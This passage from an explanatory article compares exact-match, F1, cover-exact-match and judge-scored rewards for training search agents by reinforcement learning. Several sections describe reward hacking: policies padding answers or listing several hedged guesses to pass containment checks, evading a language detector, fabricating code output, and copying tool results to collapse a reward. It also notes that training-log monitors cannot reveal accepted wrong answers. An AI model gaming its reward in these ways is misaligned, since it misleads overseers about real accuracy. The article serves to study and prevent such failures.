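# Exact-match, F1 and judge-scored answer rewards for training search agents

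## How a search agent is trained from a score on its final answer

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and then gives a final answer. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For questions with short factual answers, the score usually comes from comparing the agent's final answer with a reference answer, which is the correct answer (or list of accepted answers) stored with the question.

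Developers compare the agent's answer with the reference answer in three main ways. Exact match (EM) gives a reward of 1 if the two are the same string after minor cleanup, such as lowercasing, and 0 otherwise. Token-level F1 gives a fractional reward that rises with the share of words the two answers have in common. Judge scoring uses another language model to classify the agent's answer as right or wrong, given the question and both answers. All three only approximate correctness, and each rejects some right answers and rewards some wrong ones. Because the agent learns from these rewards, the choice of method affects how it behaves.

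### One rollout, from question to score

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of the training process, and later papers very often use it as their baseline. Training starts from an ordinary language model, mostly Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters. This model is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt through the searches to the final answer.

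The prompt is a short instruction for the model to reason inside one pair of tags, put any search query inside a second pair, and put the final answer inside a third, without a detailed explanation. It contains no advice on how to search well.

One of their printed rollouts concerns a women's fragrance called Curious. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind it was born, and the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". The rollout runs as follows:

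1. The model writes a line of reasoning and then a query, "Curious fragrance information", between the search tags.
2. The closing search tag halts generation. The software around the model cuts out the query, sends it to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the results (three passages by default) into the text. One passage names Britney Spears.
3. The model carries on from this longer text. It searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and gets a passage with McComb, Mississippi in it.
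4. It searches a third time, for the location of McComb, although it already has what it needs.
5. It writes "McComb, Mississippi" between the answer tags, which ends the rollout.
6. The scoring program extracts the text between the answer tags, compares it with the reference answer, finds a match and returns 1.

Jin and colleagues set a default limit of four actions, which three searches and an answer use up. If the model doesn't produce a query or an answer, the software inserts a sentence telling it to rethink, and this also counts as an action. On the same question, a model they trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which scores 0.

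The 1 or 0 is an outcome reward, a score given once, at the end of a rollout, for the final answer. The scoring program ignores the reasoning, the queries and the passages, so an agent that answered from memory where Britney Spears was born would get the same 1. This reward is still enough to teach a model to search. In a training run with the 7-billion-parameter model, responses got shorter for about 100 steps as the model dropped filler words, then got longer as it searched more. The finished agent averaged 0.431 EM over seven question sets. Models of the same size averaged 0.304 with one fixed round of retrieval and 0.276 with reinforcement learning but no search engine.

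### From the score to an update

The training algorithm uses the reward to update the policy. It compares each rollout's reward with a baseline, which represents the expected reward. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. Roughly, the algorithm raises the probability of every token in a rollout if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

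Search-R1 uses an algorithm called PPO by default, which trains a second model to predict the reward and takes the prediction as its baseline. GRPO, the main alternative, does without the second model. It samples a group of rollouts on the same question and compares each one with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The GRPO version of Search-R1 samples five rollouts per question. If two score 1 and three score 0, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failed one about −0.82. If only one succeeds, it gets +2 and the others get −0.5 each, so a rare success counts for more.

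If all five earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. Search-R1's objective also contains a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, which can still move the policy a little but carries no information about which answer was right. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, that groups with identical rewards are common even with a perfect check, and that one GRPO variant, DAPO, filters them out.

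Whether rollouts with the same score change the policy depends on the baseline. PPO's baseline is a predicted reward, which can differ from the score the rollouts share, so they can still change the policy. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) normalizes over a whole batch of questions, so five rollouts that all score zero on one question still push the policy away from what it wrote.

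If the reference answer is in a form that the agent never writes, all five rollouts score 0 whether or not they are right, and under GRPO this tie drops the question from training. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,321 of its 9,000 training questions had supporting documents missing from the widely used 2018 Wikipedia copy. These questions would have done no harm if every rollout had scored 0, but the Search-R1 agent got 1,697 of them right at least once, including 831 that it got right in every rollout. The other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, had mixed rewards, so the policy was probably learning from lucky or remembered answers on them rather than from good searches. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice among the four training methods compared in the paper.

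The retrieved passages in a rollout must be left out of the update because the policy did not write them. Otherwise, a right answer would make the model more likely to generate those passages itself and a wrong answer would make it less likely, which has little to do with choosing queries. Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens, so the model still reads them but they contribute nothing to the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimizes. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and the 3-billion-parameter model's was 0.303 with it and 0.262 without. The other systems described below whose training code is documented in any detail also mask retrieved text.

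GRPO with an outcome reward gives the same advantage to every token that the policy wrote in a rollout. In the fragrance example, the unnecessary third search gets as much credit as the second, which found the answer. Jin and colleagues, however, interpret the third search as the model verifying its own conclusion. *ABSeeker* (2026), a method for training agents on long web searches, scores steps separately because a single score reinforces bad steps in successful rollouts and penalizes useful steps in failed ones. Its 4-billion-parameter agent reaches 55.3% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions.

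The complaint is fair, but rewarding intermediate steps does not reliably produce better agents. When Zhao and colleagues compared plain EM with three step-level methods under the same conditions, plain EM had the best average in three of five settings. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried a bonus for retrieving a passage that contains the reference answer. It lowered the average of a 3-billion-parameter model under PPO from 0.389 to 0.340, and in three other comparisons it made little difference or did slight harm. A reward for using the tags correctly was more useful, at least for models without prior instruction training. It had raised the same model's average from 0.303 to 0.389. These systems therefore still learn mainly from the final-answer score, which makes its quality important.

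### The question sets and the rewards in use

Most of this research uses the same few public question sets. The questions in Natural Questions (real queries from Google users) and TriviaQA mostly call for a single fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require the agent to chain several facts, as in the fragrance question. Search-R1 trains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tests on all six sets plus PopQA. The answers are nearly always short, such as a name, date or place, so it is plausible to score them by comparing strings.

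Search-R1 uses only exact match (EM) as its reward. Its developers avoided a learned reward model partly because it would require extra computation and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 instead, after a warm-up stage that ignores the answer and gives the model 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting. After the warm-up, the model earns the F1 score of its answer, minus 2 if the formatting is broken. Because F1 is at most 1, even a perfect answer cannot offset this penalty. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also uses F1. Its innovation is to replace the search engine during training with a second language model that writes the documents, which saves the cost of real searches.

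R1-Searcher++, the successor to R1-Searcher, switched to cover exact match (CEM), which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, and limited answers to ten words. Some later agents that search the live web are trained with a language model as the judge. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-v3.2 determines whether the final answer earns the outcome reward.

The reward used to train an agent can differ from the measure used to test it, so a paper that mentions a judge may use it only for testing. R1-Searcher trains on F1, but its developers test it with CEM and a GPT-4o-mini judge. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026), a paper on web agents, uses GPT-4o to judge final answers at test time.

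### What checking errors do to training

In another rollout from the Search-R1 paper, EM rejects a right answer. The question asks for the title of the debut album by the band Weezer, and the reference answer is "The Blue Album". The agent found a passage that describes the debut as self-titled and gives "The Blue Album" as its common nickname, and it answered "Weezer". EM scores this answer 0, and the paper lists the rollout as a failure, even though a self-titled album by Weezer is titled *Weezer*. Rejecting a right answer is called a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is called a false positive.

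A little algebra shows what such errors do to the reward. Let p be the policy's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are really right. Let t be the probability that a right answer passes the check, and f the probability that a wrong one does. Right answers contribute p × t to the average reward and wrong answers contribute (1 − p) × f. Added together and rearranged:

average reward = f + (t − f)p

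Suppose a check that is strict about wording accepts 70% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones (t = 0.7 and f = 0.02, chosen for illustration). The average reward is then 0.02 + 0.68p, where p is the agent's accuracy. An agent that is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.36, and a perfect agent gets only 0.70. Raising accuracy from 40% to 50% raises the reward by 0.068 instead of 0.10. The reward understates the agent's accuracy in these cases, but it still rises whenever accuracy does.

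*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies this to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant f drops out and only t − f remains. The expected gap in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is t − f divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At 50% accuracy, that gap is about 1.42 for the check above and 2 for a perfect check. In their model, the policy learns as long as t is greater than f, drifts if the two are equal, and gets steadily worse if wrong answers pass more often than right ones. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, the change from improving to worsening came where t equals f, as the theory predicts.

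False negatives also produce more ties. For an agent with 20% accuracy and five independent rollouts, a perfect check returns all zeros about 33% of the time, and a check with t = 0.7 and f = 0.02 does so about 43% of the time. Real errors are probably spread less evenly than this calculation assumes. Gupta and Joshi report that failures of rule-based checkers tend to cluster within a group of rollouts, although this may partly reflect the difficulty of the question. A check with t = 0.7 may well work on most questions and reject every right answer on the rest.

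Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. This holds under their assumptions if training is unlimited, but in actual runs noise can also lower the final score. In their experiments with t − f held at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, only about 4 points below its result with clean rewards, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. The formula does not predict this difference between models.

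A larger problem with the formula is that it treats t and f as fixed, which is reasonable only if the errors don't depend on how an answer is written. If they do, the policy can change t and f by writing differently.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how a checker's errors affect training. It trained two small models on long decimal sums, where the true answer is always available, and compared random errors with errors that followed a pattern. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. Patterned false negatives, in which the checker consistently rejected certain kinds of correct answers, had a similar effect because the models learned to avoid writing answers that triggered them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, the other inserted repetitive words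 that made the language detector fail, and both then improved at arithmetic.

Patterned false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Almost every group was then tied at a reward of 1, and learning stalled well short of the result with a sound checker. When the checker accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it. They mostly kept their reasoning intact but again levelled off too low. When the trigger was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker, according to Gupta and Joshi.

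The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by keeping only those on one side of the true answer. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse because the reward consistently pushed the models toward overestimates or underestimates. The outcome depended more on how often the model already showed the rewarded behavior and whether that behavior tended to accompany correct answers.

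How far this carries over to search agents is uncertain, because these were arithmetic tasks with artificial faults. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model and most concern mathematics. But search agents show the same kind of behaviour. In R1-Searcher++, Song and colleagues introduced the ten-word limit because the policy had learned to write longer answers, which were more likely to contain the reference answer.

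A habit like that raises f. Suppose f rises from 0.02 to 0.5, t stays at 0.7, and the agent's accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. The average reward still rises from 0.36 to 0.58, so anyone watching the reward curve would conclude that training was going well.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that studying the training logs more closely would not reveal whether a checker has accepted wrong answers. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Correctness affects the training record only through the checker, so the prompts, responses and rewards are the same whether the accepted answers are all right or partly wrong. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to audit a sample of the accepted answers by other means. They also show that feeding the audit results back into training can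 reduce the accepted errors and raise the share of correct responses, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward.

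## Exact match and cover exact match

Moya, Thornley and Lin's proof concerns a checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Exact match (EM), by contrast, rarely rewards a wrong answer but rejects many right ones because their wording differs from the reference answer.

### How the check runs

A typical EM program goes through these steps once a rollout has ended:

1. It looks for the answer tags and extracts the text between them.
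2. It converts that text to lower case.
3. It deletes punctuation marks.
4. It deletes the words "a", "an" and "the".
5. It reduces every run of spaces to a single space and trims the ends.
6. It does the same to each accepted answer and compares the strings. If the agent's answer is identical to any of them, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The cleanup before the comparison is called normalization. In an example from the documentation of DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, "The Eiffel Tower" passes against a list that contains "Eiffel Tower". Implementations differ slightly. For example, the *qa reward* in AgentFly, a library for training agents, has special rules for answers such as "yes" and "no".

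Normalization introduces a few errors. The usual code deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so "Jay-Z" becomes "jayz" and doesn't match "Jay Z". It also turns "3.5 million" into "35 million", so EM treats the two as equal, one of the rare cases where it accepts a wrong answer. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a guide to writing such checks, advises developers to remove only the differences that don't matter for the task. A decimal point matters in a number, but the usual code normalizes every answer the same way, including numbers.

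If the program finds no answer to extract, the usual reward is 0, as in NVIDIA's sample code. Extraction can also go wrong. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), a blog post about retraining Search-R1 in many configurations, prints logs from a model that had broken down. In one log, the model's response is filled with exclamation marks, but the extracted answer is "and". The post attributes this to odd output from the broken model, but the instructions are a more likely source. Search-R1's prompt mentions the opening and closing answer tags with "and" between them, and a program that scans the whole text for anything between two answer tags would extract that word. The software's message after an invalid action describes the search tags in the same way, and may well describe the answer tags that way too.

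This mistake doesn't harm an EM reward, since "and" is almost never a reference answer. But anyone counting extracted answers in the logs would think the model was still answering. NVIDIA's guide warns about this kind of error, where a loose search pattern extracts stray prose as an answer.

### Right answers that exact match rejects

*AetherSearch Eval*, a published test set for search agents, includes the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics?" Its only accepted answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". An agent that answers "Wilhelm Röntgen" or "Röntgen" scores 0. An agent that gives the full name without the umlaut also scores 0, because normalization doesn't remove accents. Other questions in the set have as many as 230 accepted answers, so the risk of a false negative varies widely between questions.

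The table below shows the common kinds of rejection and a few wrong answers. The last column gives the reward under cover exact match (CEM), which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer. The examples are invented, except for the Röntgen and McComb reference answers.

| Reference answer | Agent's answer | Right? | EM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | Wilhelm Röntgen | yes | 0 | 0 |
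| March 4, 1952 | 4 March 1952 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | twelve | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 8,848 | 8,848 metres | yes | 0 | 1 |
| McComb, Mississippi | She was born in McComb, Mississippi | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1912 | 1911 or 1912 | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | unknown | no | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5 million | 35 million | no | 1 | 1 |

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, give some idea of how often extra words cause a rejection. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, and scored the same outputs both ways. At the best point of one training run, 39.5% of the answers to 3,531 test questions matched a reference answer exactly and 46.1% contained one, so about one in seven of the answers that contained the reference failed EM.

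This is only a rough guide to EM's false negatives. Some of those extra answers may be wrong, since containment also accepts hedges like "1911 or 1912". Neither figure includes correct answers in a different form, such as "Wilhelm Röntgen". Finding the true rate would require a human grader, whereas Sun and Kazakov were comparing two programs.

The rate also depends on the model, and training should lower it. A policy that loses reward for answering in full sentences or adding units can learn to stop. Search-R1's prompt helps from the start by asking for a bare answer. The models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments also adapted to patterned false negatives. Part of the rise in EM during training can therefore come from better formatting rather than better searching.

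Other rejections are harder to train away. An agent can't tell from the Nobel Prize question that the reference answer includes a middle name. It can learn the most common convention in the training set, but it will keep scoring 0 on questions whose reference answers depart from that convention.

### What strictness buys and what it costs

The strictness that causes these rejections also gives the agent no reason to hedge. Suppose an agent assigns a treaty's date a probability of 0.4 for 1911, 0.3 for 1912 and 0.2 for 1913. Under EM, its best answer is "1911", with an expected reward of 0.4, and listing two or three years earns nothing. Under CEM, listing all three years has an expected reward of 0.9, their combined probability. An agent trained on EM can therefore raise its reward by searching until one candidate stands out, whereas an agent trained on CEM can get much of the same benefit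 by listing more candidates.

Jin and colleagues justify Search-R1's rule-based reward on other grounds. They cite the computation a learned reward model would require, the sensitivity of large-scale training to the form of the reward, and the precedent of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model whose developers also avoided a learned reward model. Unlike DeepSeek-R1's developers, they give no reward for correct formatting because, they say, the trained model already keeps to the required structure.

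That omission matters because EM gives the same 0 to a wrong answer and to no answer at all. If a model rarely produces a well-formed answer, EM has almost nothing to reward. Sun and Kazakov seem to have run into this problem when they reimplemented the Search-R1 recipe for their knowledge graph, using its published settings and a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. After training, none of the 3,531 test outputs had a valid format, the model made no tool calls, and its EM score was 0. They also tried a reward that was half EM and half F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, along with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. That run also ended with no valid outputs.

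The starting point probably explains much of the failure. Sun and Kazakov began their reward comparisons from a model they had fine-tuned on 5,000 example rollouts. That model used nearly all of its five allowed tool turns and answered about one question in a thousand correctly. At that rate, all eight independent rollouts in a group fail about 99% of the time, so almost every group is tied at 0. Search-R1 started from a much better position. Models of the same size already averaged 0.304 on its question sets with one fixed round of retrieval, and at that accuracy five independent rollouts all fail only about 16% of the time.

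The model could answer many of the questions from memory. When Sun and Kazakov added rewards for valid tool calls, for querying the right relations and for reasoning that fitted the calls, EM rose to 32.5%, but only one of the 3,531 answers was both correct and visibly drawn from a tool result. The model could therefore have earned many rewards of 1 in the EM-only run if it had written its answers in the required form. A small reward for using that form would have distinguished well-formed wrong answers from malformed outputs, since EM alone gives both a 0.

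There are good reasons not to expect the same outcome with text search. The knowledge-graph tool has four commands, which list an entity's incoming or outgoing relations, or the entities at the other end of a relation. Entities appear as codes such as "m.0d3k14", and at least 99% of mistaken calls return the same empty list, with no indication of what went wrong. A Wikipedia search engine, by contrast, returns readable passages for almost any query, and language models have seen much similar text before this training begins. Sun and Kazakov also describe their run as a reimplementation rather than a reproduction, and report only one random seed.

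With text search, the recipe usually works at first. In the runs plotted in *search r1 does the model actually learn to search*, test scores climbed, peaked within the first 50 to 200 steps and then crashed. Most of the runs in the post eventually collapsed, and the models stopped writing valid search tags. The published scores come from the peak, so they don't show what happens if training continues.

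The reward was also slow to reflect the problem. One question in the post asks which of two magazines, *Jewish Currents* or *Card Player*, is a progressive quarterly. The model's reasoning began in English, then broke down into fragments of a dozen writing systems mixed with pieces of program code. It still answered "Jewish Currents" and got a reward of 1. EM scored the answer correctly, but a blind guess between two named candidates is right about half the time. The post recommends monitoring the reasoning as well as the score, which seems sensible given how long the score can stay high.

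### Cover exact match

Song and colleagues adopted CEM for R1-Searcher++ partly because they considered EM too strict. CEM only checks that the answer contains the reference, so it accepts answers that EM rejects for extra words, such as a unit or a full sentence. It still gives 0 to an answer that is shorter than the reference, such as "Wilhelm Röntgen", or that puts the same date in a different order.

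A simple containment check compares characters rather than words, so it can find the reference answer inside a longer word or number. For example, "no" appears inside "know", so an agent that answers "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question gets a reward of 1 whenever the reference answer is "no". "Iran" appears inside "Tirana", and "12" inside "2012". Normalization deletes both words of the band name The The, leaving an empty string, which every answer contains.

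Requiring whole words to match prevents most of these accidents, but it still allows wrong answers that contain the reference as a complete word, such as "not Paris" or "Paris or London". Lists of possible answers, like the second example, are the more serious problem in training because they work on nearly every question and a policy can learn to write them.

Song and colleagues introduced the ten-word limit in R1-Searcher++ to curb the policy's tendency to write longer answers. Any answer over the limit scores 0, even if it contains the reference. The cap limits hedging but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Ten words are enough for ten different years or five two-word names, so all three candidates for the treaty date would fit. Song and colleagues say only that the cap alleviates the problem. It also creates a new kind of false negative. The full title *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned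 to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* has thirteen words, so an agent that gives it in full earns 0, while "Dr. Strangelove" can pass if the reference is equally short. Few factual questions have answers that long, and the limit is the same for every question, so a policy can learn to stay under it.

In R1-Searcher++, hedging could earn both the answer reward and a bonus for searching less. Neither EM nor CEM itself penalizes searching. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* tested the effect of this under EM by breaking the search engine during training. When every search returned random passages, which misled the models and lowered their reward, the models stopped searching within about 150 steps. When every search returned nothing, one model went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2, since useless searches did not lower its reward.

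Song and colleagues wanted their agent to rely more on what it already knew, so they added a bonus for the correct rollouts that used the fewest searches. The bonus grows, up to a limit, with the variation in the number of searches among rollouts on the same question. Because a rollout counts as correct if it passes the capped CEM check, a short list of guesses from memory, with no searches, could earn both the answer reward and the bonus.

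The finished agent's results show little sign that this happened on a large scale. Song and colleagues tested it with F1 and a GPT-4o-mini judge instead of CEM. They report that it beat a strong baseline by up to 4.3% and searched 42.9% less than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A judge may accept some hedged answers, but an agent that mostly wrote lists of answers would probably have done worse.

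Sun and Kazakov found a more destructive exploit in a different containment reward. Part of their reward depended on whether an entity returned by the tool appeared word for word in the agent's answer, without reference to the correct answer. The share of answers that were correct and contained a tool result rose from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 steps. Over the next 50 steps it fell to 0, while tool calls dropped from three per question to one. They think the policy had learned to make a single call, copy any entity from the result and stop. The collapse occurred with all four random seeds, but not in three further runs that gave this part of the reward only after two different successful calls.

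EM fell from 39.5% to 0 in the collapse, but 12.1% of those outputs still contained the reference answer. Some of these may have been correct answers in a broken format and others accidental matches, and the containment score does not separate them.

### The long answers reported in ZeroSearch

Sun and colleagues give a puzzling reason for training ZeroSearch on F1. They say that when they used exact match as the reward in preliminary experiments, the policy tended to write excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the correct one.

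Strict equality gives a policy no such incentive. If "McComb, Mississippi" earns 1, adding any word other than an article reduces the reward to 0, so a long answer that merely includes the reference also earns 0. The behaviour the paper describes is what Song and colleagues saw under CEM, and the explanation is nearly the same. The preliminary experiments probably used a containment check that the paper calls exact match.

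The paper's definitions do not resolve the matter. Sun and colleagues define EM as strict equality after normalization, but that definition is for the scores they report at test time. Their section on rewards gives a formula for F1 but none for the EM reward they tried first. Answers could also have grown longer for a reason other than the incentive. For example, when every attempt at a question scores 0, the reward puts little pressure on length. That would explain long answers, but not the incentive the paper describes.

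The label "exact match" does not reliably show what a program computes. For example, DSPy's exact-match function has an optional setting to accept any answer whose F1 score against a reference reaches a chosen threshold. Anyone comparing results from different papers would need to see the reward code.

The main ZeroSearch experiments don't compare F1 with other rewards, because ZeroSearch used F1 to train every reinforcement learning method, including its version of Search-R1. If the preliminary reward was a containment check, the paper's observation is a good reason to prefer F1 to CEM, but it doesn't show whether F1 is better than strict EM.

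## Token-level F1: partial credit and the incentive to pad

Token-level F1 scores an answer from 0 to 1 based on how many words it shares with the reference answer. An answer that lacks a middle name loses only part of the reward, whereas exact match (EM) gives it nothing. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes F1 as a more common training reward than EM. Like EM, F1 takes only a few lines of code and needs no second model, but shared words are a rough guide to whether an answer is right.

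### How the score is computed

The program normalizes both answers, splits them into words and counts the words they have in common. Precision is the fraction of the agent's words that appear in the reference answer. Recall is the fraction of the reference answer's words that appear in the agent's answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

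Let c be the number of shared words, P the number of words in the agent's answer and G the number in the reference answer. Precision is then c/P, recall is c/G, and the formula simplifies to:

F1 = 2c ÷ (P + G)

R1-Searcher (Song et al.) and ZeroSearch (Sun et al.) both use this short form as their answer reward. The score is 0 if the predicted and reference answers have no words in common.

If the reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", "Wilhelm Röntgen" earns 0.8 because it matches two of the three words, while "Röntgen" alone earns 0.5. "She was born in McComb, Mississippi" also earns 0.5 against "McComb, Mississippi", because its recall is perfect but only two of its six words match. Word order makes no difference, so "4 March 1952" earns the full 1 against "March 4, 1952", but "Twelve" earns 0 against "12".

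Implementations of F1 differ in ways that affect the reward. Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets of words, so a repeated word counts once, whereas R1-Searcher's formula uses word counts. If the reference answer is "New York, New York", the answer "New York" earns 1 with sets and 0.67 with counts. Wan and colleagues normalize only case and punctuation. If a program keeps articles, "The Eiffel Tower" earns 0.8 against "Eiffel Tower" instead of 1.

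When a question has several accepted answers, the usual convention is to compute F1 against each one and keep the highest score. This works when the answers are alternative names for the same thing, but a question that asks for several items needs a score that matches whole items instead of words.

Yes-or-no questions need a separate rule. Under plain F1, an agent that answers "yes no" scores 2/3 on every one of them, which is more than the 1/2 it would average by guessing. The evaluation script published with HotpotQA prevents this by giving 0 whenever the predicted or reference answer is "yes" or "no" and the two are not identical. This creates a new false negative, because a correct answer such as "yes, both are" also scores 0.

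### When an extra word pays

Suppose an answer currently has c matching words, and the agent could add one more word that has a probability q of being a new match. The expected F1 of the longer answer is 2(c + q) ÷ (P + G + 1). This is higher than the current score if:

(c + q)(P + G) > c(P + G + 1)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves q > c ÷ (P + G), where the right-hand side is half the current F1. An extra word therefore raises the expected reward exactly when its chance of being a new match is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.8, the word needs more than a 40% chance, and at 0.2 it needs more than 10%.

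An agent doesn't know its current overlap, but the same rule holds with expected F1 in place of current F1, as long as the length of the reference answer is fixed. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a closely related result for programs that decide which labels to attach to an item. If the program's probabilities are accurate, it should include every label whose probability exceeds half the best achievable F1. If it has no information, it should include every label. An agent with ten equally likely one-word answers is in much the same position. Naming one gives an average F1 of 0.10 and naming all ten gives about 0.18, so the incentive to pad is strongest on the questions where the agent knows least.

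The same thing happens with whole answers. Suppose there are two candidates of equal length with no words in common, one of them is right, and the likelier one has probability p. Naming only the likelier one earns an average F1 of p. Naming both earns an F1 of 2/3, because the answer contains every reference word but is twice as long as the reference. Naming both therefore gives a higher average F1 whenever p is below 2/3, although it earns 0 under EM.

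This assumes that the agent joins the candidates without an extra word. "1911, 1912" earns 2/3 if either year is right, but "1911 or 1912" earns only 1/2, which removes the advantage of hedging when the correct answer is one word. "1911/1912" earns 0 under the usual normalization, which deletes the slash and turns the two years into a single token. Training would therefore favor separating the candidates with a comma if the policy learned to hedge.

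The table applies this to the treaty from the previous section, which the agent dates to 1911 with probability 0.4, to 1912 with 0.3 and to 1913 with 0.2. It shows the expected reward for each answer under EM, F1 and cover exact match (CEM).

| Agent's answer | EM | F1 | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1911, 1912 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 1911, 1912, 1913 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Under F1, listing two candidates is worthwhile but listing three is slightly worse, whereas CEM keeps rewarding longer lists. F1 limits padding because a list of j equally long candidates can score at most 2 ÷ (j + 1).

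The precision term in F1 discourages padding. *MaskSearch* (2025) describes training with token-level recall alone, which does not penalize extra words. The model added a lot of irrelevant information, making its answers much longer, and they did worse when another language model assessed them. A length penalty shortened the answers considerably, but the model then listed candidate answers within the shorter length.

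Hedging also reduces the value of another search. If two candidates are equally likely, a search that settles the question raises the expected reward by 0.5 under EM. The gain is only 0.33 under F1, because listing both candidates already scores 0.67, and zero under CEM, because listing both already scores 1.

The rule about extra words can also favour vague answers. If the reference answer is "June 16, 1911", an agent that writes only "June 16" scores 0.8. Adding a year improves the expected score only if the year is more than 40% likely to be right. An agent that is 30% sure of the year would score better on average by leaving it out, although the person asking might need the year most.

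These calculations show which answers the reward favours, but a policy does not always learn to write them. Training can only reinforce lists that already appear in some rollouts, and a prompt that asks for a bare answer makes such lists rare. Whether F1-trained agents write longer answers depends on the training run.

### Errors in both directions

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with the verdicts of a language model, Gemini Flash, on 1,176 question-answer pairs. They found wrong answers with high F1 scores and right answers with an F1 of 0. The table gives some of their examples.

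| Question | Reference answer | Agent's answer | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of topological invariants in a physics model | 2ℤ | ℤ₂ | no | 1.00 |
| A composer's date of birth | 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | no | 0.67 |
| A director's birthday | June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | no | 0.67 |
| Illustrator of an Oz book | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| Population of an island in 2020 | 56000 | 56,000 | yes | 0 |
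| Which stanza? | 2 | Second | yes | 0 |
| How did Dunkin' Donuts help? | a commercial | Through advertisements | yes | 0 |
| BAFTA for best actor, 2015 | eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | yes | 0 |

The mathematical error is the most serious because F1 gives the wrong answer full marks. 2ℤ is the infinite set of even integers and ℤ₂ is a group with two elements, but the two expressions contain the same symbols, and F1 ignores their order.

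The dates and the name all score 0.67 because each answer has three words, two of which match, so F1 is 4/6. But the words in an answer are rarely equally informative. An agent may easily find the day and month of a director's birth and have trouble only with the year, yet F1 still gives it two thirds of the full reward when the year is wrong.

Some of the zeros come from formatting problems rather than from F1 itself. Wan and colleagues say that they remove punctuation before comparing answers, which should turn "56,000" into "56000" and give a score of 1. Their code probably replaced the comma with a space or left it in place. The Redmayne zero comes from a badly formatted reference answer. The stanza and the advertisements are better evidence against F1, because cleaning up the text cannot make a synonym match. Both also score zero under EM.

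The catalogue gives examples but no error rates, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. That would also depend on how the agent writes. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints a 62-word answer that correctly names the polar explorer Karl Weyprecht and then describes his career. A language model judged the agents' answers in that paper, so the length did no harm. F1 would give this answer about 0.06, far less than it would give a date with the wrong year.

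### Whether partial credit tracks progress

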